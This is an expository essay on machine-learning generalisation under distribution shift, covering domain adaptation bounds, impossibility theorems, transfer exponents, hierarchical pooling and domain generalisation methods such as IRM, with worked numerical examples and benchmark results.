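The distance between two barrels of coloured balls is easy to estimate, because a thousand draws from each show roughly how common each colour is. Counting doesn't work for photographs and long texts, because they almost never recur. Two samples from the same camera will have no photograph in common, so a tester who treated each sample as a complete distribution would calculate a distance of 1 when the true distance is 0. Weber and colleagues note that any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance from a finite sample. Importance weighting has the same problem because, as Ben-David and colleagues observe, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones.

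A tester can get a lower limit on the distance by training a second network to tell source cases from target cases. If the network is right 90 percent of the time on new cases, half from each distribution, the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. But the bounds need an upper limit, and a network that does no better than chance doesn't provide one, because a different network might still tell the cases apart.

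The true distance is also often large, because small differences add up. Suppose a text has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time in the source and 60 percent of the time in the target. The distance for any one feature is 0.1. But a source text has about 500 of the features and a target text about 600, each with a standard deviation of about 16, so you can almost always tell where a text came from by counting them. The distance for whole texts is therefore above 0.99, which is too large for the total variation bound to be useful.

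Many of these differences may not affect the rule. If one hospital prints its name in the corner of every scan and another does not, the distance between their scans is 1 and some density ratios are infinite, even for a rule that ignores the corner. Barber and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for the errors as well as the raw data. The distance between two distributions of errors is never larger than the distance between the distributions of data they came from, and is often much smaller.

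For a rule that either passes or fails each case, the distance between the two distributions of results equals the change in the failure rate. A bound based on this distance is as tight as possible, but it is circular, because measuring the distance requires labelled target cases, which a tester could use to measure the failure rate directly. Distances tailored to a particular set of rules are a compromise, since they ignore some irrelevant differences and need no target labels.

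Knowing how the environment changed sometimes gives an upper limit on the distance. If a hospital opens a ward that accounts for 2 percent of its patients, and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.02, however detailed the records are. The hospital can get the 2 percent figure by counting patients in the new ward, but its old records can't establish that nothing else changed.

### The claim about the slightest difference

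Yudkowsky's claim that "the slightest difference in context" leaves no statistical guarantee is correct if it means that the original guarantee no longer applies without adjustment. Even after a small change, Hoeffding's margin around the source failure rate may not contain the target failure rate.

Some guarantee survives a change of distribution if the distance is known to be small, and it weakens gradually as the distance grows. A distance of 0.001 can add at most 0.1 percentage points to a failure rate, and every bound given here for a fixed rule approaches the source figure as the distance shrinks to zero. Ben-David and colleagues likewise write that changed distributions in general are not an "all-or-nothing" situation. If the distance is unknown, it could be 1, and the only remaining limit on the failure rate is 100 percent.

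The tank story shows why the word "slightest" is misleading. Suppose we describe each picture only by whether it contains a tank and whether the sky is cloudy. The researchers' pictures had only two of the four combinations, in equal numbers. If the Pentagon's pictures had all four in equal numbers, the distance is 0.5, and the bound allows a network with no errors on the first set to be wrong about half of the second. A network that detects clouds would be wrong about exactly half. A change in the weather seems slight to a person, but the distance here is half of its maximum, and anyone who knew that would have expected that the network might do no better than chance.

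Yudkowsky's practical warning therefore holds wherever nobody can put an upper limit on the distance between the two distributions. His example of microscopic smiling faces fits this condition, because a machine that could manufacture them might produce enough to make up any share of its later inputs.

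## When a learned rule carries over to a new distribution

The bounds based on distance apply to a rule that already exists. Developers often first need to know whether they can use data from one environment to learn a rule that will work in another. For example, a hospital with few labelled records might train a sepsis predictor on another hospital's records. Researchers call this problem *domain adaptation*. The learner has plenty of labelled source cases, but all or nearly all of its target cases are unlabelled. It chooses a rule from a set, such as all cut-offs on a blood test or all neural networks of a given design. A distance that counts only the differences these rules can detect can give a much tighter bound than the total variation distance.

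### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For yes-or-no questions, every rule $f$ in the set satisfies

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + D + \lambda.$$

The target error is at most the source error plus a *divergence* $D$ and a *joint error* $\lambda$. To find the divergence, take any two rules in the set and compare how often they disagree under the source with how often they disagree under the target. $D$ is the largest gap for any pair:

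$$D = \max_{g,h}\,|P(g\neq h) - Q(g\neq h)|.$$

The joint error is the smallest total of source error and target error that a single rule in the set can achieve.

The divergence $D$ can be much smaller than the total variation distance, as the texts with 1,000 yes-or-no features show. Their total variation distance was above 0.99, because anyone who counts the features can tell source texts from target texts. Suppose every rule in the set either checks one feature or gives the same answer to every text. The pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target is then a one-feature rule and a constant one. They disagree on 50 percent of source texts and 60 percent of target texts, so $D$ is only 0.1. Adding a rule that checks whether a text has more than 550 of the features raises $D$ above 0.99. A richer set of rules can lower the joint error, but it can also raise $D$.

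To prove the bound, let $g$ be the rule with the smallest joint error. If $f$ is wrong about a target case, then either $g$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so $R_Q(f) \le R_Q(g) + Q(f\neq g)$. Moving from target to source changes the rate of disagreement by at most $D$. When $f$ and $g$ disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong, so $P(f\neq g) \le R_P(f) + R_P(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

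Many papers write $\tfrac12 d$ in place of $D$, because Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence $d$ as twice the largest gap. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, drop the 2 from the definition and call the constant inessential. That is true for their argument, but in a numerical calculation the factor has to match the definition, because halving a divergence that lacks the 2 gives a limit that the target error can exceed.

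Developers can estimate $D$ from unlabelled cases. As with the total variation distance, they look for the classifier that best tells source cases from target cases, but they consider only classifiers that pick out the cases on which two rules in the set disagree. When the rules are cut-offs on a patient's temperature, each classifier picks out a temperature range. If the best classifier mistakes 30 percent of source cases for target cases and 30 percent of target cases for source cases, the estimate of $D$ is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4.

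Restricting the search makes an upper limit possible, which a classifier could not provide for the total variation distance. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the margin of error for $m$ unlabelled cases from each environment, at confidence $1-\delta$, as

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $v$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules that set a cut-off on one measurement. At 95 percent confidence, the margin for these rules is about 19 points with 10,000 cases from each environment and 2.3 points with a million. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the margin would usually exceed 100 points. We also can't be sure that training has found the network that best separates the two samples.

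The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct target labels. If only the definition of sepsis changes, the divergence is zero, but there may be no rule that does well under both definitions. Source labels give only a lower limit, since the joint error is at least the lowest source error of any rule in the set.

The bound can also be loose when the two distributions are identical. Suppose label noise makes even the best rule err on 10 percent of cases. The joint error is then 20 percent, so the bound for that rule is 30 percent. Redko and colleagues describe another version, which measures how far a rule departs from the best source rule and gives exactly 10 percent here.

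### Why an unchanged labelling rule is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and colleagues, proves that an assumption of covariate shift, meaning that each input has the same right answer in both environments, cannot replace the requirement of a small joint error. Covariate shift is not enough when combined with only a small divergence or only a small joint error. In either case, there are distributions on which every learning method can fail, however many labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases it has. For some way of labelling the target, the method has at least an even chance of being wrong about half or more of the target cases.

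A large divergence can cause this even when the joint error is zero. Suppose a rule flags patients as ill if their temperature is above some cut-off. The source patients are all healthy, with temperatures below 37°C, while the target patients all have temperatures between 39 and 41°C. Cut-offs of 38°C and 42°C both fit the source data perfectly. If the true cut-off is 38°C, every target patient is ill, and if it is 42°C, none is. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so in one of them it must be wrong about at least half of the target patients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form of this argument, which applies whenever the target produces inputs that the source never does and nothing restricts their labels.

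The case of a small divergence is more surprising. One construction in the survey by Redko and colleagues interleaves source and target points along a line. Suppose the points are 100 houses on a street. The source contains the odd-numbered houses, whose correct label is no, and the target contains the even-numbered houses, whose correct label is yes. Each rule in the set labels every house below some number yes and the rest no.

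Two such rules disagree on one unbroken stretch of the street, and any stretch has almost as many odd houses as even ones, so the divergence is only 1/50, or 0.02. Covariate shift also holds, since "yes if the number is even" is correct for both environments. The best source rule labels every house no, which makes no errors on the source but gets every target house wrong. The joint error is 1, because any cut-off that gets more even houses right gets at least as many odd houses wrong. If the even houses had all been no, the same rule would have been perfect, and a learner without target labels could not tell the two cases apart.

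If the divergence and the joint error are both small, a learner can pick the rule with the lowest source error. Redko and colleagues point out that assuming covariate shift then adds nothing to the guarantee. But a small joint error is an assumption about the target's correct labels, and unlabelled cases cannot establish it.

Unlabelled target cases can still be necessary. Suppose an alarm should sound for patients with very low or very high blood pressure, but the device allows only one cut-off. In the source, a third of patients have low pressure, a third normal and a third high. In the target, half have normal pressure, and the rest all have low pressure or all have high pressure. Each possible target has a cut-off that classifies every patient correctly, but the source data can't determine which one to use. The wrong one misclassifies half of the target cases. No patient is more than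 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source, so the problem can arise even when the density ratio is small. A few unlabelled readings from the target would solve it by showing which group of ill patients is present.

Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of cases a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. In some settings, however, most of these cases can be unlabelled ones from the target, and the learner needs no more labelled source cases than in ordinary learning.

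### When matching the distributions makes things worse

Developers can shrink the divergence in the domain adaptation bound by transforming the inputs so that source and target look alike. A *domain-adversarial network* does this with two networks that train against each other. One converts each input into features, and the other learns to predict from those features which environment the input came from. The first learns to produce features that make the second fail but keep the information needed to answer source cases correctly.

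Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a simple example in which this strategy fully achieves its aim but ruins the rule. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The transformation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

| | Original input | Transformed input | Right answer |
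|---|---|---|---|
| Source, lower half | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Source, upper half | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 1 | Yes |
| Target, lower half | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Target, upper half | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | No |

Before the transformation, the rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every case correctly in both environments. Afterwards, both sets of inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. But any answer a rule gives for a transformed input is right in one environment and wrong in the other. The source and target error rates therefore add up to 100 percent, so a rule with no source errors is wrong about every target case.

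The domain adaptation bound still holds, because the transformation raised the joint error from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels would see only a perfect match between source and target inputs and a perfect source score. Subtracting each target input from 2 would have worked, because it also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1 and lines up its right answers with those of the source. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs give no reason to prefer one transformation to the other.

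Matching also causes errors when an answer is more common in one environment than in the other. Newsletters, for example, made up 10 percent of the university's mail and 50 percent of the marketing firm's. If a newsletter filter relies on features with the same distribution in both places, it must label the same share of mail as newsletters in both. Its error rate in each place is at least the gap between that share and the true one, and the two gaps add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers features whose distributions match only partly.

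They then trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images, which differ in how common each digit is. In four transfers, accuracy on the target rose quickly, within ten rounds of training, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory, although the decline could have come from features that confused one digit with another as well as from the difference in frequencies. A developer would want to stop training at the peak, but finding it requires target labels.

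### Measuring concept shift when the inputs do not overlap

Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces the joint error with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between the source's and the target's right answers for the same input. They calculate this average once over the source's inputs and once over the target's, and use the smaller figure.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that this measure has no definite value when the environments produce different inputs. In the numerical example, computing it requires the source's right answer to an input of 1.25, but source inputs never go above 0. The concept shift can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how we extend each labelling rule beyond its own inputs, and no amount of data would determine its value.

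They compare each source case with similar target cases instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport to pair the two distributions so that paired cases are close on average, with a small penalty for departing from random pairing so that there is only one best pairing. The concept shift is then the average difference between the right answers for paired cases, which has a definite value even if no input occurs in both environments.

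In the example, every original source input lies below every target input, so all pairings have the same average distance of 2. The penalty therefore selects random pairing. Partners then have different right answers half the time, so the concept shift is 0.5. After the harmful transformation, if the penalty is small, each source input has partners with almost the same value but the opposite right answer. The average distance between partners falls to nearly 0, but the concept shift rises to nearly 1, so the new measure detects the damage that matching did.

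Chen and Xia's bound on the target error is the sum of three terms. The first is the source error. The second is the distance between partners, multiplied by a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. The third is the concept shift, multiplied by a limit on how fast the loss can change with the right answer. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one covers numerical predictions, questions with many possible answers, and cases where the same input can have different right answers.

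Chen and Xia also show how to estimate both shifts from samples. When inputs have many dimensions, two samples from the same distribution look far apart. To correct for this, they split each sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to adjust the distance between source and target. Noisy labels can still make the estimate of concept shift somewhat too high.

In one test, they trained a small network on 60 families of enzymes to predict a temperature that indicates how stable an enzyme is, then tested it on 120 other families. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the measured errors. Much of the error came from concept shift, which would explain why thousands of contestants in a public competition had struggled with the same data. On a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

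The method needs labelled cases from both environments, so it does not get around the impossibility theorems. Anyone with those labels could also measure the target error directly. The method is useful because it separates the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of changed answers, which need different remedies. More varied source data may help with unfamiliar inputs, but it can't fix errors that occur because the right answers have changed.

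Another response to the impossibility theorems is to let the learner decline to produce a rule. Zhao's 2026 monograph describes *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the learner checks unlabelled target cases and either produces a rule with low target error or rejects the target sample.

### How many target examples a source example is worth

Source data alone can often bring a learner's target error lower than these bounds suggest, as Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) show in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. The bounds suggest a minimum error because the divergence or distance in each of them stays the same however many source cases the learner has.

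They work with *excess error*, which is how much worse a rule does than the best rule in the set. Write $\mathcal{E}_P(f)$ for a rule's excess error on the source and $\mathcal{E}_Q(f)$ for its excess error on the target. A number $\rho$ is a *transfer exponent* if, for some constant $C$, every rule in the set satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(f)^{\rho} \le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(f).$$

For example, suppose the right rule is a cut-off on a blood test, and the source hospital sees mostly clear cases. The share of patients between the right cut-off and a point at distance $t$ is $t^2$ at the source hospital and $t$ at the target hospital. A learned cut-off that is off by 0.01 then misclassifies one source patient in 10,000 but one target patient in 100. Here $\rho = 2$ and $C = 1$. Learning the cut-off accurately takes many source patients because few of them are borderline cases, which are needed to locate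 it exactly.

With noise-free labels, excess error on the source falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ source examples, so excess error on the target falls in proportion to $1/n^{1/\rho}$. In effect, $n$ source examples count as

$$n^{1/\rho}$$

target examples. A million source examples are worth 1,000 target examples if $\rho$ is 2, and 100 if $\rho$ is 3. Raising that 100 to 200 would take eight million source examples. The same formula holds with noisy labels if both environments are equally noisy. It leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, and it assumes that the best source rule is also the best target rule. If it is not, its extra error on the target remains, however much source data the learner has.

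If labels are noise-free and unchanged, and no input is more than $B$ times as common in the target as in the source, then $\rho$ is 1 and each source example keeps a fixed fraction of its value. In the hospital example, the target-to-source density ratio grows without limit near the cut-off, and the value of each additional source example shrinks.

Transfer can succeed even when the distance is large. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right cut-off is 0.5. The divergence $D$ is 0.5, because the range from 0 to 1 contains half of the source and all of the target. The domain adaptation bound on target error is therefore never below 50 percent. But any cut-off's target error is at most twice its source error, so the target error shrinks towards zero as source data accumulate. The divergence is large because it is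 defined over every pair of rules, including bad rules that a learner with enough source data would already have discarded.

A rule can carry over even when the two environments share no inputs. For example, a learner could train on small batches of a mixture and apply a rule that depends only on the ratio of two ingredients to large batches. The total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite, but if each ratio is as common in the large batches as in the small ones, every rule of this kind has the same error on both. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a geometric version of this example. The transfer depends on choosing a set of rules that ignore batch size, and the small batches cannot show whether batch size matters.

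The transfer exponent can also depend on the direction of transfer, unlike a symmetric measure such as the total variation distance. Moving from a hospital with many borderline patients to one with mostly clear cases is easier than the reverse. If the source has more borderline cases than the target, $\rho$ can be less than 1, and source examples can then be more useful than target examples. Cleaner source labels, for example from a controlled laboratory, can have a similar effect.

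### What target labels add

A few target labels can reveal a failure that unlabelled data would not reveal. In the example with transformed numbers, the rule with a perfect source score would get all of the first ten labelled target cases wrong. If a rule instead gets 100 random target cases right, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 3 percent on its target error, however different the environments are.

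Target labels can also help the learner choose a rule. Redko and colleagues describe a formula for how much weight to give them compared with source labels. If the divergence, its margin of error and the joint error add up to $A$, and the VC dimension is $v$, the formula gives the source labels no weight once there are about $v/A^2$ target labels. With $v = 10$ and $A = 0.1$, this is 1,000 labels. The formula minimises an upper bound on the error, so the source data may still be useful beyond that point if the bound is loose.

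Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to constants and slowly growing factors, a learner can do as well as possible by using only the source sample or only the target sample, whichever is more informative. If a million source examples are as informative as 1,000 target examples, adding 100 target labels barely improves the rule, and with 10,000 target labels the source data hardly matter. But the learner usually doesn't know $\rho$, so it can't tell in advance which sample is more informative. Testing both learned rules on held-out target cases can require many target labels, because small differences in error are hard to detect.

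Their method instead finds every rule whose error on the target sample is close to the lowest, then picks the one with the lowest source error. It does nearly as well as we could if we knew which sample to trust. If the source is misleading, the target labels have already excluded the rules that do much worse on the target, so the result is about as good as the target sample alone allows.

The best use of a labeling budget depends on both the transfer exponent $\rho$ and the price of labels. Suppose a source label costs 1 cent and a target label costs $10 because it needs an expert. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 1 percent with noise-free labels takes about 100 target labels, which cost $1,000. If $\rho$ is 2, about 10,000 source labels reach the same error for $100. If $\rho$ is 3, it takes a million source labels, which cost $10,000.

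Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that comes close to the cheaper option without knowing $\rho$. It buys both source and target labels in batches, doubling its spending each time, until either sample is sufficient. It judges the source sample by comparing how all the rules that fit the source labels about equally well answer unlabelled target cases. If the answers hardly differ, it doesn't matter which of these rules the learner picks, and more source labels would add little. The procedure assumes that the best source rule is also the best target rule, which the learner cannot confirm from unlabelled cases.

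## Learning from several environments and judging that a new one is similar

A developer with data from several environments can see how much they differ, which is evidence about how much the next one will differ. Data from a single environment don't provide this evidence, however many cases they include.

Suppose a tester draws a million balls from one barrel and all of them are white. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.0003 percent of the balls in that barrel are red. The tester now wants to know how many of the factory's other barrels are bad, meaning that half of their balls are red. For this question, the million draws count as only one observation, of one good barrel. Even if 95 percent of all barrels were bad, the tester would have had a 5 percent chance of picking a good one, so the tester cannot rule that out at 95 percent confidence.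 Eight good barrels would lower the upper limit on the share of bad barrels to 31 percent, and 59 would lower it to 5 percent. These limits assume that the tester picks barrels at random from all those the factory makes.

### Predicting a ninth environment

A *hierarchical model* describes the variation within environments and between them. Each environment $j$ has its own failure rate $\theta_j$, drawn from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The cases in that environment are then i.i.d., and each fails with probability $\theta_j$.

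Suppose eight companies use the same chatbot, and its failure rates there have a mean of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. The natural forecast for a ninth company is 3 percent. This can be wrong because the ninth company differs from the average company, typically by 2 points. It can also be wrong because the mean of eight companies is only an estimate of the mean of all companies, with a typical error of $2/\sqrt{8} = 0.7$ points. The two errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the forecast has a typical error of

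$$\sqrt{2^2 + \frac{2^2}{8}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

This assumes we know the eight rates exactly. With only 100 cases from each company, the typical error would be 2.2 points, so collecting a million from each would hardly improve the forecast. Data from 80 companies would lower the error to 2.01 points. No amount of data from other companies can bring it below 2, because the companies' true rates differ by that much.

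Eight companies also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If failure rates follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points. Allowing for this uncertainty, the ninth company's rate could be as high as about 8 percent. The bell curve is only an approximation, since failure rates cannot be negative.

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives an upper limit on the ninth company's failure rate without assuming that the rates follow a particular curve. If the nine companies are exchangeable, the ninth has a one in nine chance of having the highest failure rate. The tester can therefore be 89 percent confident that the ninth company's rate will not exceed the highest of the other eight. Reaching 95 percent confidence this way takes 19 other companies.

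### Partial pooling

Once the ninth company has supplied some cases of its own, the tester can combine them with what the other companies show. If a share $y$ of its $n$ cases failed, a standard estimate of its failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{n}{n+k}\,y + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\mu, \qquad k = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2} - 1.$$

Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, because it lies between using only the company's own cases and treating all companies as one. With a mean of 3 percent and a spread of 2 points, $k$ is about 72. If 8 of the ninth company's first 100 cases fail, the estimate is 5.9 percent rather than 8 percent. If 800 of 10,000 fail, the estimate is almost 8 percent.

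The number $k$ is an effective sample size. Everything the tester knows about the other companies is worth about 72 cases from the ninth, even if each of the others supplied a million cases. It is worth slightly less when the mean and spread are estimates. If the companies' failure rates varied by only 0.2 points, the same knowledge would be worth about 7,300 cases.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested a form of partial pooling on baseball players. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of at-bats that produce a hit, so each player is a barrel and each at-bat a ball. The players' abilities seemed to vary only about half as much as luck makes averages vary over 45 at-bats, so the method moved each average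 about four fifths of the way towards the group's mean. Its total squared error was 3.5 times smaller than that of the raw averages, and its predictions were closer to the actual rest-of-season averages for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because an unusually good hitter would be a hard test. Clemente began the season batting .400. The method predicted .290, and he actually hit .346. A variant that limits how far any estimate can move predicted .334 and reduced the total error further. Baseball fans already knew that Clemente was exceptional, but the method did not use that knowledge.

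The mathematician Charles Stein had shown why such pooling works. As Efron and Morris (1977) explain, a forecaster with three or more players can expect a smaller total error from pooling than from using each player's separate average, whatever the players' true abilities. Pooling can still make the estimate for one particular player much worse, because the theorem concerns only the total error. Someone releasing a system in an unusual environment faces the same risk as someone forecasting Clemente's season.

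### When one barrel is evidence about another

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what we have to assume to learn about one barrel from another. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) recounts his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, we may treat all their tosses as exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses of one may tell us nothing about the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one should still influence our predictions about the other, but less directly.

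De Finetti called the general case *partial exchangeability*. Reordering the draws from one barrel does not change the joint probability of the draws, but swapping draws between barrels may. He proved that anyone whose predictions have this symmetry, for sequences of any length, must predict as if the contents of all the barrels were first chosen together from a joint distribution, and draws were then made independently from each barrel. Draws from one barrel are evidence about another only through this joint distribution. If it makes the contents independent, the other barrels provide no evidence, and if it makes them identical, a draw from any barrel is equally good evidence about all of them.

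The chatbot forecast also assumes that the companies are exchangeable. The same 2024 survey gives an example from medicine. If several hospitals test a treatment at the same dose, we might treat the hospitals as exchangeable. If they use different doses, a better model makes the success rates at two hospitals similar when their doses are similar. Sometimes a higher rate in one group should even lower the forecast for another. *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information* (2023) points out that pulling estimates together is undesirable when groups tend to differ. For example, if two clinics share a town's patients and one takes the hard cases, a high failure rate at one is a reason to expect a low rate at the other.

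Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that de Finetti saw exchangeability as a personal judgement about a situation, and that making it required knowledge. De Finetti therefore rejected the idea that someone who knows nothing about the barrels should treat them all alike. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related difficulty. A person watching coin tosses may be unsure whether they come from a stable chance process, follow a fixed pattern or each depend on the one before. That person's beliefs are a mixture of these possibilities, and the mixture has none of the symmetries that de Finetti's theorems need. Likewise, if a tester suspects that the factory's machine is drifting, not knowing the direction of the drift does not justify treating its barrels as exchangeable.

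### The search for what stays constant

Developers can use pooling to predict how well a finished system will do. They can also use several environments during training, to look for a relationship that holds in all of them and may therefore hold in a new one. Researchers call this problem *domain generalisation*. It differs from domain adaptation in that the learner has no data from the target environment.

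In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed *invariant causal prediction*. It assumes that the causes of an outcome predict it in the same way in every environment, unless something changes how the outcome itself comes about. The method tests whether each subset of the measured variables has the same relationship with the outcome in all environments. It then returns the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

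Suppose infections cause sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but some hospitals order them more readily than others. A patient's infection then indicates the same risk of sepsis at every hospital, so it passes the test. An antibiotic order indicates a different risk at different hospitals, so every subset of variables that includes it fails. If sepsis rates also differ between hospitals because their patients have different infections, the empty subset fails too, and the method returns infection alone.

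At a chosen level of confidence, all the variables the method returns are real causes. This guarantee assumes that the hospitals do not differ in how infection leads to sepsis, and the basic version also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both infection and sepsis. The hospitals must differ in other ways, because if they were all alike, every subset of variables would pass, including the empty one, and the method would return nothing.

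Testing subsets makes little sense for photographs, where no single pixel causes anything. *Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, lets a network construct the variables. The network turns each input into features $\phi(x)$, and a simple classifier $w$ bases its answer on them. With $R_e$ for the risk in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

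The condition requires the same classifier to be the best one for these features in every training environment. Meeting it exactly is too hard for large networks, so developers add a penalty to the loss that grows when a small change to the classifier would improve its performance in some environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below five or not. They reversed a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape agreed with its label 75 percent of the time. Its colour agreed with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, and this difference was the only sign in the training data that colour was unreliable. In the test environment, colour agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, which was the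 better guide in both training environments, and classified only 17 percent of the test pictures correctly. A network trained with IRM classified 67 percent correctly.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than unreliable features, so two environments may be too few. They also showed that, with more flexible networks, a rule can satisfy IRM's condition almost perfectly and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on test cases unlike the training cases. In the same year, Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical version of IRM can miss the relationship that stays constant across environments, even with unlimited data, on problems much like the coloured digits.

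### Special methods against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four inventors, ran a much larger comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, comparing eight special methods, including IRM, with ordinary training, which pools the data from all the training environments and minimises the average loss. Each time, they held back one environment for testing. In the PACS collection, for example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches.

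Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using held-out cases from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy on the hidden environments and IRM averaged 66.0 percent. The best special method was CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across environments. It averaged 67.2 percent.

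On the coloured digits, the results depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. IRM scored 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0, averaged over the choice of hidden environment. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose the settings using labelled cases from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2 and ordinary training 58.5. IRM was therefore far better on the problem its inventors had designed it for, but only when the settings were chosen with information that a developer facing a new environment would not have.

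Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results for special methods on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered copies of the training images, and accept that these might improve the special methods too. They conclude that each method assumes something different stays constant across environments, and that none of these assumptions can be tested in advance.

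Researchers have reported many improvements since then, but several are smaller on closer examination. One specialized method had a published accuracy of 56.4 percent on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations. In a rerun reported in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), it reached 50.3 percent, while ordinary training reached 49.0. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a method that beats ordinary training on five collections of real images, but its settings were chosen using cases from the hidden environment.

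Gains can also depend on how much of the network a method trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a causal method that beat its rivals by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three collections when the main part of the network stayed fixed. In a test on PACS that trained the whole network, the method scored 95.0 percent, compared with 95.1 for ordinary training and 95.2 for IRM.

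Some methods still beat ordinary training. In the PACS results in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scored 83.8 percent, IRM scored 81.1, and a newer method called Fishr scored 85.5. Combining many networks does not require any theory of what stays constant across environments, and according to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), it generally beats both ordinary training and the special methods. However, every network has to be trained, and that paper combined 18.

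In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the largest recent comparison, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine sources such as video and sound, rather than on photographs alone. For judging the sentiment of speech, the best special method scored only 66.6 percent, against 65.6 for ordinary training. The gain was substantial for diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method scored 78.2 percent and ordinary training 69.9. But a method that did very well at recognising actions in video came last at diagnosing motors, slightly below ordinary training, so a developer cannot pick a method by its record on a different task. Networks trained on the target environment itself diagnosed 99.9 percent of motors correctly, so even the best special method closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and training on the target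 environment.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, offer an explanation for why ordinary training performs well. In most of the standard image collections, one rule works well in every environment, because a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. Pooling the data is a sensible way to find that rule. They prove that under concept shift, when the right answer depends on the environment, a rule learned from pooled data does worse than one that also receives information about the environment.

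Suppose two equally large groups of readers judge whether comments are offensive. On a fifth of the comments, 90 percent of the readers within each group agree, but the two groups favor opposite answers. A pooled rule has to give one group's answer on each of these comments, so its overall accuracy is 8 percentage points lower than that of a rule that takes the reader's group into account. A method that looks for one constant rule does not help, because the information that would improve its predictions is what changes between environments. Abdelsamea and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical imaging, where forcing a network to ignore differences between populations may remove information that doctors need for a diagnosis.

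### When more sources do not help

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove that a learner with many sources cannot always tell from the data alone which ones to trust, even when the same rule is best in every source and in the target.

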